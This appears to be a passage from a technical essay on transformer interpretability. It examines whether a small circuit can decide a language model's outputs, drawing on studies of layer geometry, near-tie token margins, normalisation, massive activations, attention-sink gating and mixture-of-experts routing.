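*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions in which the layers of language models write. In five of seven model families, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled the previous layer's output. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. For independent random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, a cosine below −0.1 would be a six-sigma event. The opposition was absent early in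 training and developed during pretraining, so it is learned. This is a reason to doubt premise 3.

The opposition is less surprising in a fairer comparison. When Patrawala and colleagues drew the two vectors independently from the two layers' actual outputs, a typical case of opposition was only a three-sigma event. If a typical cosine is −0.2, cosines of about 0.07 must arise by chance, as they would in a random space with only about 225 dimensions. Layers seem to write in a much narrower range of directions than the size of the stream suggests. If w lies within that range, replacing 4,096 with 225 reduces the ratio for 1,024 competitors from 2 to about 0.5. This estimate is rough because it applies a result about whole layers to smaller components, and w may lie mostly outside the range. Still, it shows that the figure of 2 is sensitive to the assumed number of dimensions.

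Agreement also varies with depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds that in most of the pretrained models it examines, middle layers write nearly at right angles to the existing stream, while later layers write increasingly in its direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, according to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), much of the first half of the network tends to erase what the stream contains. A circuit in the middle may therefore compete with contributions that resemble noise, while one near the output is more likely to compete with contributions that agree. However, these cosines compare each write with the whole stream, and two writes can be perpendicular overall yet have the same small projection onto w.

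### Near-ties

A write can change the answer on a prompt if it opposes and exceeds the margin left by the other writes, even if it is small compared with their typical total. Suppose that the rest of the network's contribution to the margin between "yes" and "no" varies across prompts as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10s, and that one component adds s in favour of "yes". The component changes the answer only when the rest favours "no" by less than s. This happens on about 4 percent of prompts, which is the area under the normal curve between 0 and a tenth of a standard deviation.

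Over 50 independent choices of this kind, the chance that the component changes at least one is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87 percent

Independence is again an idealisation. If all 50 choices depended on the same underlying uncertainty, the chance of at least one change would stay at 4 percent. Assuming a mean of zero also makes changes more likely. If the rest of the network favours "no" by 20s on average, with the same spread, the component changes about 0.6 percent of choices, and the chance of at least one change in 50 is about 26 percent.

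For real models, the important number is how often the top two tokens are close. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives a rule for small disturbances:

share of choices that change ≈ (density of margins at zero) × (average size of the shift in the margin) / 2

The density is the fraction of positions per nat of margin, measured right next to a tie. Dividing by two accounts for a disturbance with no preferred direction, which widens the margin as often as it narrows it. A component that always pushed for the runner-up would change twice as many choices. For each kind of text, the median ratio of observed to predicted changes across combinations of models and texts was between 0.93 and 1.09, although these models were disturbed by compression rather than a circuit. Felicio also found that the density falls as the margin grows, so near-ties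 are more common than margins in any other interval of the same width.

Even rounding errors can decide some token choices. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, had Qwen3-0.6B write up to 128 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. They then repeated this with a mathematically equivalent procedure that rounds differently because it checks several guessed tokens in one pass. The text changed on 60 percent of 150 prompts, and on 32 percent it had changed by the 64th token. If every token had the same independent chance of causing the first change, the 32 percent would have grown to 54 percent by the 128th token. This is fairly close to the observed 60 percent, so independence is a reasonable approximation here. In this and two similar comparisons, every first difference occurred where the top two logits were within 0.375 of each other, as they were at only 10.9 percent of positions.

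Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, show that the top token changes exactly when a disturbance raises a rival's logit, relative to the leader's, by more than the margin between them. In TinyLlama, the size of this margin distinguished the steps where the token changed from those where it did not, while the total error accumulated over 22 layers did not. The median margin was about 0.00001 where the outputs first diverged and 5.9 at matching steps in outputs that agreed.

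A single changed token often alters everything after it, because the model reads its own text as it writes. With Qwen2.5-3B, switching between two 16-bit number formats changed whether the final answer was correct on 19 percent of mathematics problems. But many near-ties are between wordings that mean the same thing. When the same model wrote short programs, the two formats produced identical text for only 26.2 percent of tasks, but the programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 97.6 percent. A component that could decide only near-ties might therefore change many words without changing many results.

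Training can also make near-ties rarer. Nagisettygari (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, fine-tuned models with a penalty for small gaps between the top two logits. On mathematics problems, this reduced the number of changed tokens by 35 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

### What normalisation does to the margin

So far the calculation has compared projections and ignored the final normalisation. To include it, split the final state into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. Let r be the projection of everything except the circuit, let b now stand for the projection of the circuit's write, and let S be the length of the perpendicular part, whichever components it comes from. The length of the whole state is √(S² + (r + b)²), and ρ is this length divided by √d. Writing |w| for the length of w, the margin becomes

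margin = |w| · √d · (r + b) / √(S² + (r + b)²)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, |w| was 10, the final state had a projection of 1 onto w, and S was 7. The formula gives 10 × √2 × 1/√50 = 2 nats, as before.

The fraction on the right always lies between −1 and 1, so the margin cannot exceed |w| · √d, which is about 14.1 nats in the example. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves the underlying geometric fact that the output of root-mean-square normalisation always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the learned gains. A longer write can therefore move the output along this surface but not off it. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root for numerical stability (*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, 2026), but this barely affects the result.

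Because of the cap, each further increase in an already large write raises the margin by less. Suppose that 1,024 writes of length s oppose the circuit, with a total projection of −10 s along w and a combined length of about 32 s perpendicular to it. Without the circuit, the margin is −0.30 times the cap. If the circuit adds 20 s along w, the margin rises to +0.30 times the cap. Adding 40 s raises it to +0.68, and adding 110 s raises it to +0.95.

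Normalisation cannot change which option wins, because ρ is positive and the margin has the same sign as r + b. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that multiplying the whole input by a positive number leaves the output the same. The winner therefore depends on how the circuit's projection compares with r, whatever the stream's length. Even in a stream of length 1,000, a write with a projection of 1 reverses the choice when r is −0.5.

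Through its perpendicular part, a component can make a model less decisive without favouring either option. This matters when the model samples its output from the probabilities instead of always taking the top token. In the two-dimensional example, adding 7 to the second coordinate doubles S and reduces the margin from 2 nats to about 1. "Yes" is still more likely, but its probability relative to "no" drops from 88 to 73 percent.

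Older models that use LayerNorm are an exception. The constant that LayerNorm adds after the division can favour one of the two tokens, and it does not shrink when the stream grows. If it opposes the rest of the margin, a large enough increase in S will reverse the choice.

Normalisation inside the network has no such guarantee either. When an unrelated write makes the stream longer, normalisation reduces the neuron's input, so a neuron that responds only above a threshold may stop responding. That can remove the neuron's contribution to r and so change the winner, even though the unrelated write has no projection onto w.

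## What the output layer reads, and what very large writes do

A choice between two tokens depends on one direction, the w of the earlier equations. But a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and each pair has its own w. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens contains about 512 million pairs. Premise 1 helps a small circuit only if the choices it needs to influence depend on directions it can write in.

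### How many directions the unembedding reads

Every w lies in the residual stream, so at most d of them can be linearly independent, where d is the number of coordinates in the stream. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) expresses this as a limit on rank. A table of logits with a row for each context and a column for each token has rank at most d, however many contexts it includes. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, computes logits for 201,088 tokens from a stream with 2,880 coordinates. A write that changes one margin will therefore usually change many others.

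Singular value decomposition shows which directions the unembedding reads most strongly. It gives a set of perpendicular directions in the stream, each with a singular value, which is the length of the change in the logit vector when the normalised state moves one unit along that direction. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports the twenty largest singular values for three models. The largest was 1.9 times the second in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen's other nineteen values fell only from 22.9 to 14.3. These figures include any shift common to all logits, which cancels in every margin, so they may overstate the importance of the top direction.

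Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found a similar shape in Llama 2, with a single large value followed by a tail that drops only at the very end. The top direction largely tracks how common a token is, and a component that writes along such a direction can influence many choices at once. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons that do roughly this, raising or lowering each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Such a neuron affects every choice between a common word and a rare one, but not a choice between two equally common words. Most choices depend at least partly on the thousands of other directions.

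### Weakly read directions can still decide

A direction with a small singular value can still determine which token a model writes. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens and the stream has two coordinates. The unembedding row for "sofa" is (10, 0.5), the row for "couch" is (10, −0.5), and the rows for "river" and "Tuesday" are both (−10, 0). The singular values are 20 for the first coordinate and about 0.7 for the second. Moving the normalised state one unit along the first coordinate changes all four logits by 10 but leaves the margin between "sofa" and "couch" unchanged. Moving it one unit along the second changes this margin by 1 nat. If the sentence so far is "She sat down on the", nearly all the probability is on those two words, so the second coordinate determines which one the model writes.

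Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether real models behave like this. For ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, Xu sorted the unembedding's singular directions into twenty bands by singular value. Xu then replaced the final state's component in the lowest band with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. Nothing comes after the unembedding, so no later part of the model could compensate. The lowest-band changes moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

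The two measures differ because they give different weights to pairs of tokens. With V tokens in the vocabulary, and after removing any shift common to all logits:

squared length of the logit change = (1/V) × sum over pairs of (change in the pair's margin)²

change in the prediction ≈ (1/2) × sum over pairs of p₁ p₂ (change in the pair's margin)²

The second formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence for small changes. Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two tokens in a pair. Almost all pairs consist of tokens with a negligible chance of appearing, so these pairs make up most of the first sum but add little to the second. Xu found that the bottom band accounts for a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

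The bottom-band change altered the prediction more than random changes did in only 47 to 68 percent of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. Over most of the spectrum, the change in prediction per unit of logit change was within about a factor of two of the value for random changes.

Premise 1 passes this test, but singular values are a poor guide to decision directions. An investigator who ranks components by how far they move the logits could miss one that decides between close candidates. When two rows are nearly equal, their difference w is short, which shrinks every component's contribution to that margin by the same factor. The model becomes less confident, but a component doesn't need a longer write to change which candidate wins.

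### Where prompts differ most

Decision directions might also lie among the directions in which the stream varies most from prompt to prompt. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the angle between these directions and the unembedding row of the token the model predicts. Averaged across the layers of ten instruction-tuned models, the angle was 84 to 87 degrees, depending on the set of prompts. At the last layer it was about 73 to 82 degrees.

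Guda suggests that models keep most of their variation from affecting the prediction. The angles are weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a stream of 4,096 coordinates typically meet at about 89 degrees. At the last layer, the prediction is closer to the directions of greatest variance than a random direction would be. The winning token's row also differs from w. In the example above, the row for "sofa" makes an angle of 87 degrees with the direction that separates "sofa" from "couch".

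Guda's count of directions is more relevant to premise 1. After removing the predicted token's direction, Guda estimated how many directions carry most of the remaining variation between prompts. The average was about 4 for short questions with one-token answers and about 14 for story openings, and it did not increase with the width of the stream. The 224 questions were rewordings of only 14, so the average of 4 partly reflects how little the prompts varied. Disrupting these few directions changed the output immediately, while disrupting the next few changed it only several tokens later. Neither group projects onto the predicted token's row, so the effect must come from later components that read these directions or from the logits of rival tokens.

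"Few directions" therefore fairly describes choices with a small, fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, plus or minus, or the options in a multiple-choice test. In open-ended writing, the leading candidates change from one position to the next, and w changes with them. A neuron can write along only one direction, and an attention head with 128-dimensional value vectors, a common size, can write in at most 128 independent directions. A small circuit near the output could control one recurring choice, but to control many unrelated ones it would have to act earlier, on something that later components turn into the right tokens.

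### How one block comes to dominate the stream

Premise 2 requires a circuit to supply most of the projection that matters, and an obvious way is to write a very long vector. Massive activations come from such writes and occur at only a few token positions, mostly the first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how these activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. They split each layer into an attention block and an MLP block, which they call the feed-forward block.

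The process starts in the early attention blocks. The first token can attend only to itself, so these blocks apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, which turns its vector towards a particular direction s. The token's identity hardly matters. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them in later positions, because early heads there attend mostly to the token itself.

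One or two early blocks then write the large values. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks does this. Each neuron in this block takes two readings of the stream, using two learned vectors, and multiplies them together after passing one through a nonlinear function that hardly alters it here. In the neurons responsible, the two vectors are almost parallel, so the product is close to a square. The amount that the block adds to an affected coordinate is approximately

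λ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised copy of the stream that the block reads, s has length 1, and λ is a large constant for that coordinate. Since h has a length of √d, the amount is also λ · d · cos², where cos is the cosine between s and h. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, a typical random vector has a squared cosine of 1/4,096 and produces an output of about λ. A vector with a cosine of 0.9 produces about 3,300 λ. The affected coordinates all respond to nearly the same s, which is why they rise together and in fixed proportions.

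After that, the large values stay in the sum. Later blocks typically add values to these coordinates that are two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Close to the output, one or a few blocks (block 62 in Llama 2 7B) write values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which brings the coordinates back to normal.

Cancedda's measurements of Llama 2 13B fit this account. The MLP in the model's fourth layer (the eighth block, if attention and MLP blocks are counted separately) writes a very long vector at the first position, and the last few layers erase it. Almost all of this vector lies within the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding reads least.

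### Dominating the stream without choosing the answer

Suppose that a stream has 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1, and one of them rises to 2,000. The root-mean-square size ρ goes from 1 to about 31. Components at that position then read every other coordinate at about one thirty-first of its previous strength and the large one as almost 64, the highest value that normalisation allows. The differences between tokens nearly disappear. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors at affected positions have cosines close to 1 with each other after the early block has written. Sun and colleagues say that massive activations function as implicit parameters, meaning constants that the network keeps in the stream.

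A constant cannot select an answer, because it is the same whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". These values also usually occur at the first position, while the model produces its answer at the last, and late blocks cancel them before the output. A small part of the network can therefore supply nearly all of the stream's length at a position without affecting which token the model predicts.

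The rest of the computation may still rely on these large values, since attention heads use the positions that hold them as attention sinks. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted the large values from six trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which alternate full attention with a cheaper linear form. Before each full-attention layer, they set the four largest coordinates at the first position to zero. Mean accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent, with the largest drops on tasks that require finding a fact in a long text. In the two models where they deleted four random coordinates instead, retrieval stayed near normal. The loss remained substantial when they held the normalisation divisor at its original value, so rescaling alone does not explain it. This contradicts the dilution argument's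 claim that removing a small part changes little, although the network depends on this small part without using it to select an output.

A network that has never had massive activations does not miss them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with various changes to the design:

| Design | Perplexity (lower is better) | Share of heads with a strong sink | Largest activation |
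|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| An input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

The redesigned models predicted text at least as well as the standard one. Together with the deletion experiment, this suggests that language modelling does not require massive activations, and that networks come to rely on them because the standard design produces them.

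*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) suggests why training produces massive activations. When many later positions attend to the first token, gradients from all of them flow back to it. In the models they examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Normalisation weakens a gradient roughly in proportion to the length of the vector it normalises, so a very long vector limits this gradient. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models with a change that affected only the gradients. The attention sinks remained, but the massive activations became much smaller. If this is right, a write can be enormous because that stabilised training, and its length doesn't indicate whether it influences a choice.

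### Neurons that change only the confidence

Some large writes do reach the output at the position where the model answers. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues examined neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. These have unusually large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly. Training penalised large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues reasoned that the neurons must be useful in some other way.

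"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" reports that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding drop almost to zero for the last dozen or so of its 768 directions, and that entropy neurons write almost entirely within those directions. Their writes lengthen the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation shrinks the gaps between all the token logits together. This raises the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens, but leaves the ranking of the tokens nearly the same.

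To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron twice, once letting the normalisation divisor change and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same either way. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the divisor fixed. They found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B.

The geometry explains why these neurons need large weights. If a write is perpendicular to everything else in the stream, its length combines with the stream's by Pythagoras's theorem. To reduce all margins by 10 percent, it must make the stream 1/0.9 times as long, which takes a write of

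√((1/0.9)² − 1) ≈ 0.48

times the stream's length. Halving the margins takes a write 1.7 times as long as the stream. A write that partly lines up with what is already in the weakly read directions can be shorter.

When GPT-2 Small reads a passage that repeats itself, its predictions become very confident during the repeat. Holding one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first reading lowered the entropy during the repeat by up to 70 percent. The neuron acts as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model's prediction is correct and preventing a large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

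Xu's results suggest that not every write into weakly read directions is this harmless. Xu's bottom band covers 5 percent of the directions, but less than 2 percent of the directions in GPT-2 Small have near-zero singular values. The other directions in such a band can have singular values that are small but still large enough to separate two close candidates.

### Early and late writers

Ordinary writes also vary in length, mainly with depth. The online post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the stream becomes about 4.5 percent longer with each layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers it grows by a factor of

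1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9

A write that makes up a tenth of the stream's length at layer 5 is down to about 2 percent by layer 41.

The outputs of the attention and MLP blocks grow at about the same rate as the residual stream. If their directions were unrelated to what the stream already contains, they would be too short to produce the observed growth, so they must point partly in the same direction as the existing content. This makes that content harder for a late circuit to oppose.

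The post's favoured explanation for the growth is that normalisation makes it hard for a component to cancel an earlier write but easy to outweigh it with a slightly larger one. The first position is an exception because its contents are so predictable, which fits how precisely late blocks remove massive activations there. Elsewhere the explanation is at best partial, because the stream's norm shrinks in some of the models the post examines, and neighbouring layers in several model families partly cancel each other's output.

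The final normalisation divides all writes by the same ρ, so it does not shrink the direct contribution of early writes more than that of late ones. Late components make larger direct contributions because they write longer vectors. An early circuit has its best chance of controlling the output through the components just after it, which read its write while it is still a sizeable part of the stream and can change their own, longer writes in response.

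## Controlling what other components write: attention, neuron gates and expert routing

The dilution argument overlooks the fact that later components read what a component writes and may change their own writes in response. Let v be one component's write, and let Δv_j be the change that v causes in the write of a later component j. If ρ stays the same, the component changes the margin by

(w · v)/ρ + (w · Δv₁ + w · Δv₂ + … + w · Δv_m)/ρ

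The first term is the direct contribution. The dilution argument compares this term with the writes of all the other components and assumes those writes are fixed. The terms in the bracket are changes in those other writes, one for each of the m components that respond to v. A larger network has more of these other writes, but it may also have more components that respond to v.

A gate is a signal that changes how much other components write, without supplying what they write. It can act on an attention head's softmax, a neuron's activation or, in some models, the choice of which MLPs to run.

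### Redirecting and releasing attention heads

Because a head computes its query from the stream at the current position, a vector added there raises the scores of positions whose keys match it and lowers the scores of those whose keys point the other way. Only the differences between scores matter, because

weight₁ / weight₂ = exp(score₁ − score₂)

If an attention head gives one name in the prompt a score of 2 and another a score of 1, it puts 2.7 times as much weight on the first name as on the second. A signal that contains neither name can reverse this ratio by lowering the first score by 1 and raising the second by 1. The head then mostly copies the second name.

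A signal can also switch a head on by making its attention sink less attractive. Suppose the sink has a score of 4, two positions that match the query have scores of 2, and two others have scores of 0. The weight on the two matches is

2e² / (e⁴ + 2e² + 2e⁰) ≈ 0.21

If a signal lowers the sink's score to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the weight becomes

2e² / (e¹ + 2e² + 2e⁰) ≈ 0.76

The weights on all four ordinary positions rise by the same factor, about 3.7. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head therefore writes a vector in the same direction as before, but about 3.7 times as long.

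Suppose that ninety heads read this signal. Each contributes 0.01 nats in favour of "yes" while the sink's score is 4, and the rest of the network favours "no" by 2 nats. The margin is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the model answers "no". When the signal arrives, the ninety heads contribute about 3.3 nats in total and the margin becomes +1.3. The signal can be perpendicular to w. Its direct contribution is then zero, and ranking components by direct contribution would put the component that writes it near the bottom. Gao and Gao found a signal of this kind in Qwen3-4B, where a repeated label lowers the sink score of about ninety heads.

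The assumption that the sink's value vector is zero is close to the truth in several models. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SinkRouter*, measured value vectors in models that include Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the first token's was close to zero in every layer. If a head puts at least 1 − δ of its weight on that token, the length of its weighted average is at most

ε + δ · V

where ε is the length of the first token's value vector and V is the length of the longest other one. Their software uses this to save time. When a group of heads seems likely to attend mostly to the first token, it skips the calculation and substitutes zero, and the models stay competitive on long-text tests.

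They also found that the first token's key has a smaller norm than most other keys. A sink therefore seems to get its high score from a query that points towards its key, so a signal that turns the query away from that key can stop the head from attending to the sink.

### Heads communicate through a few directions

A gate would be hard to operate if each head's score depended on hundreds of directions in the stream. To count them, one can combine a head's query and key matrices into a single matrix and apply singular value decomposition. Ignoring a constant factor, the score becomes

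score = σ₁ (u₁ · x)(v₁ · y) + σ₂ (u₂ · x)(v₂ · y) + …

x is the stream at the current position, and y is the stream at the position the head might attend to. Each σ is a singular value, and each u and v is a unit vector. Writing along u₁ at the current position changes only the first term.

GPT-2 Small has 64 such terms per head. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) examined heads that put more than half their attention on one token. They found that usually 20 or fewer terms, and often just two or three, account for the score. Their method makes small counts more likely because it discards the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, which can include positive terms cancelled by negative ones.

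A later version of the method looks for signals whose removal would push the attention weight itself below a threshold, taking the competing positions into account. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to trace three tasks in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Most of the signals used only one singular direction. Removing some of them often had a measurable effect on the two-name task that Adhikari's small model solves, even though the stream before and after removal had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. A small change to the stream can therefore change what a later head does.

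In GPT-2 Small, a few "inhibition heads" influence which name a later "mover head" copies. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) replaced one inhibition head's output with a multiple of a single direction taken from its weights. Changing the multiple switched the mover head's attention between the first and second names. The direction roughly encodes which name to avoid by its position, whichever names the prompt contains.

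They then exchanged these signals between pairs of nearly identical prompts. On average, this removed 97.5 percent of the model's preference for the correct name but changed the answer in only 35 percent of cases. So the exchange brought the model close to a tie, and other contributions often determined its answer. Merullo and colleagues also looked for an equally narrow channel through which an earlier head changes a later head's keys, but did not find one.

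For one signal to control many heads, the heads must also read the same direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they do. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. In the attention layers, these pieces typically span several heads. If a component writes along the direction that one of these pieces of the query matrix reads, it changes the queries of all the heads that piece spans.

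A single component can also contain several independent channels. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) found such channels in both heads and MLPs. They could change a model's prediction by scaling its activity along one singular direction, for example in a task where it chooses between "he" and "she". A signal may therefore affect one function of a head without affecting its others.

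### Neurons that multiply two readings

Most recent language models use gated MLPs, whose neurons multiply two readings of the stream, like those that write massive activations in Llama 2:

write = φ(g · x) × (u · x) × c

The vectors g, u and c are fixed after training, and φ is a nonlinear function. A common choice is φ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive.

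Suppose that u · x is 3. If g · x is −4, the neuron adds almost nothing to the stream, about −0.2 times c. If a signal along g raises g · x to 2, the neuron adds about 5.3 times c. If u · x were −3, the same signal would produce −5.3 times c. The signal therefore determines how much the neuron writes, and u · x determines the sign. Both signs are common in practice. Oskin (2026), *Through the Looking Glass*, examines twelve models trained by other groups and reports that nearly half of the components that carried a prediction in gated models had negative activations.

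Oskin's most direct test of control used a model that Oskin had trained with the GPT-2 Small design and ordinary, ungated neurons. Each neuron multiplies its single reading, z, by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z, so the reading acts as its own gate. Oskin chose a neuron in layer 10 that promotes the token "around", used its weights to calculate the direction that would excite it most, and added a vector in that direction to the stream at layer 8. The neuron's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and "around" moved from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among the candidate tokens.

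To find out how much of this effect passed through the neuron, Oskin removed the neuron's write and repeated the experiment. The same vector now moved "around" only from rank 981 to rank 869. The share of the promotion that the neuron carried was

1 − (981 − 869) / (1,116 − 32) ≈ 0.90

Across twelve neurons, the figure was 86 percent. A random vector affected neither the neuron nor the token. These are favourable cases, because Oskin chose neurons that clearly promote a single token. Even so, a token at rank 32 is still far from the top.

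Another of Oskin's tests measured a vector's effect with and without a later neuron that responds to it. The vector, written at layer 8, promoted an unrelated token by a factor of 1.1 on its own. The neuron, added at layer 10, had no effect alone, but together the two promoted the token by a factor of 3.5, so the vector acted mainly through the neuron.

Oskin also built a small conditional circuit by adding two components. A head in layer 8 wrote a random direction wherever the token "did" occurred, and a neuron in layer 10 responded to that direction by promoting "good". At those positions "good" rose from rank 920 to rank 3, while elsewhere it slipped from 1,751 to 1,816. As a side effect, the pair increased the model's average loss on ordinary text by 0.111 nats. The circuit supports premise 2, because it shows that two components can nearly decide a choice in one particular situation.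 Oskin built it by hand, so it doesn't support premise 4.

### Choosing which experts run

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a router multiplies the stream by a matrix with one row per expert, adds a constant to each result, and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds up those experts' outputs, weighted by a softmax over their scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight per token.

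A router is therefore much like an unembedding whose "tokens" are experts. The difference between two of its rows is a decision direction, and a write along it can replace one expert with another. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) shows that the chosen set stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the scores of the k-th expert and the next one. Larger changes can alter the set.

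The gap between the last expert chosen and the first one rejected is small. Felicio measured it in OLMoE, which runs eight of 64 experts, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median gap was between 0.047 and 0.078 nats, depending on the model and text, and 62 to 79 percent of decisions had a gap below 0.1. Suppose the gap is 0.05, the two experts' rows differ by a vector of length 1, and the stream has 2,048 coordinates. The normalised stream then has a length of about 45, so a write about a thousandth as long as the stream closes the gap if it points in exactly the right direction.

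Small changes in the stream can easily change which experts a router chooses. Storing a model's weights with only 4 bits each slightly changes every layer's output. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B and left the routers unchanged, so any difference in routing came from the vectors that reached them. At an average layer, 31 percent of tokens got a different top expert, and 87 percent had at least one change among their eight experts.

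Most such swaps have little effect on the output. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts a 4-bit version of OLMoE chose and forced the full-precision model to make the same choices. These differed from its own choices by an average of about half an expert out of eight, nearly always at the boundary between eighth and ninth place. The forced choices raised the loss by 0.0023 nats, compared with 0.0866 for the 4-bit model, so the changes in routing accounted for only 2.7 percent of the 4-bit model's increase in loss. Sakthivel and colleagues conclude that experts with nearly equal scores can substitute for each other. Part of the reason is that the eighth-place expert has the lowest of eight weights that add up to one, so its weight can't exceed an eighth.

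*What Broke & Why* attributes differences of up to 6.7 nats between the two models' log-probabilities to the changed routing, but it does not separate the effect of routing from that of the altered weights. Felicio separated them by holding the routing fixed, and found that routing accounted for 7 to 15 percent of the changed top tokens at 4 bits. At 8 bits, where the other errors are much smaller, it accounted for 48 to 66 percent, though some of those cases may be exact ties caused by rounding. Routing may therefore account for a larger share of the effect when the disturbance is small.

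Swaps that reach further down the ranking do far more harm. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes three tests on a model that runs eight experts per token:

| Change to the routing | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Keep the chosen experts but ignore their weights | 49.7% |
| Draw eight experts at random in proportion to the router's probabilities | 310% |
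| Draw eight experts with equal chances | 1,667% |

*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that as routing noise increases, the token that would normally come first falls further down the ranking. To have a large effect through routing, a circuit therefore has to do more than break a near-tie between experts.

The choice of experts matters more at some tokens than at others, which these averages don't show. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to difficult mathematics problems. At each token, they tried 32 other sets of eight experts in the final layer, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts, and measured the probability of the solution's next token. For 79 percent of tokens, the alternatives gave it an average probability above 90 percent, so the choice of experts hardly mattered. For the 7 percent of tokens where that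 average was at most 50 percent, the usual experts gave the next token a probability of 40.2 percent, and the best set gave it 60.6 percent.

Yoon and colleagues picked the best set with hindsight, so this is closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect. But the change came from a single layer at a single position and is large enough to decide between two leading candidates. They also found that retraining only the final router, which has less than 0.001 percent of the parameters, changed how often the model solved competition problems.

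Their explanation for the poor routes is relevant to premise 4. During training, the prediction loss depends only on the experts that ran. It can lower the score of an expert that does worse than the others in the mixture, but it contains no information about what a rejected expert would have done. Training may therefore fail to remove a component that sends tokens to a tolerable expert instead of a better one.

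### The limits of gating

A signal affects only the components that respond to its direction. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that high attention scores arise when features of the query and the key line up in the same small subspaces. It also helps to know the direction precisely. When Oskin estimated a neuron's input direction from its activations instead of calculating it from its weights, the share of the effect that passed through the neuron fell from 86 to 55 percent. The right direction may also change with the input. Franco and colleagues found that models use many of the same heads for the two-name task in different languages, but that the signals between those heads are often specific to one language.

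A small circuit can control many attention heads more easily if they read the same direction. If ninety heads read one direction, a single write of length b along it gives each of them the full projection b. If they read ninety perpendicular directions, the write must be √90, or about 9.5, times as long to have projection b onto each. The dilution argument then partly applies again, because the circuit must divide its output among many directions.

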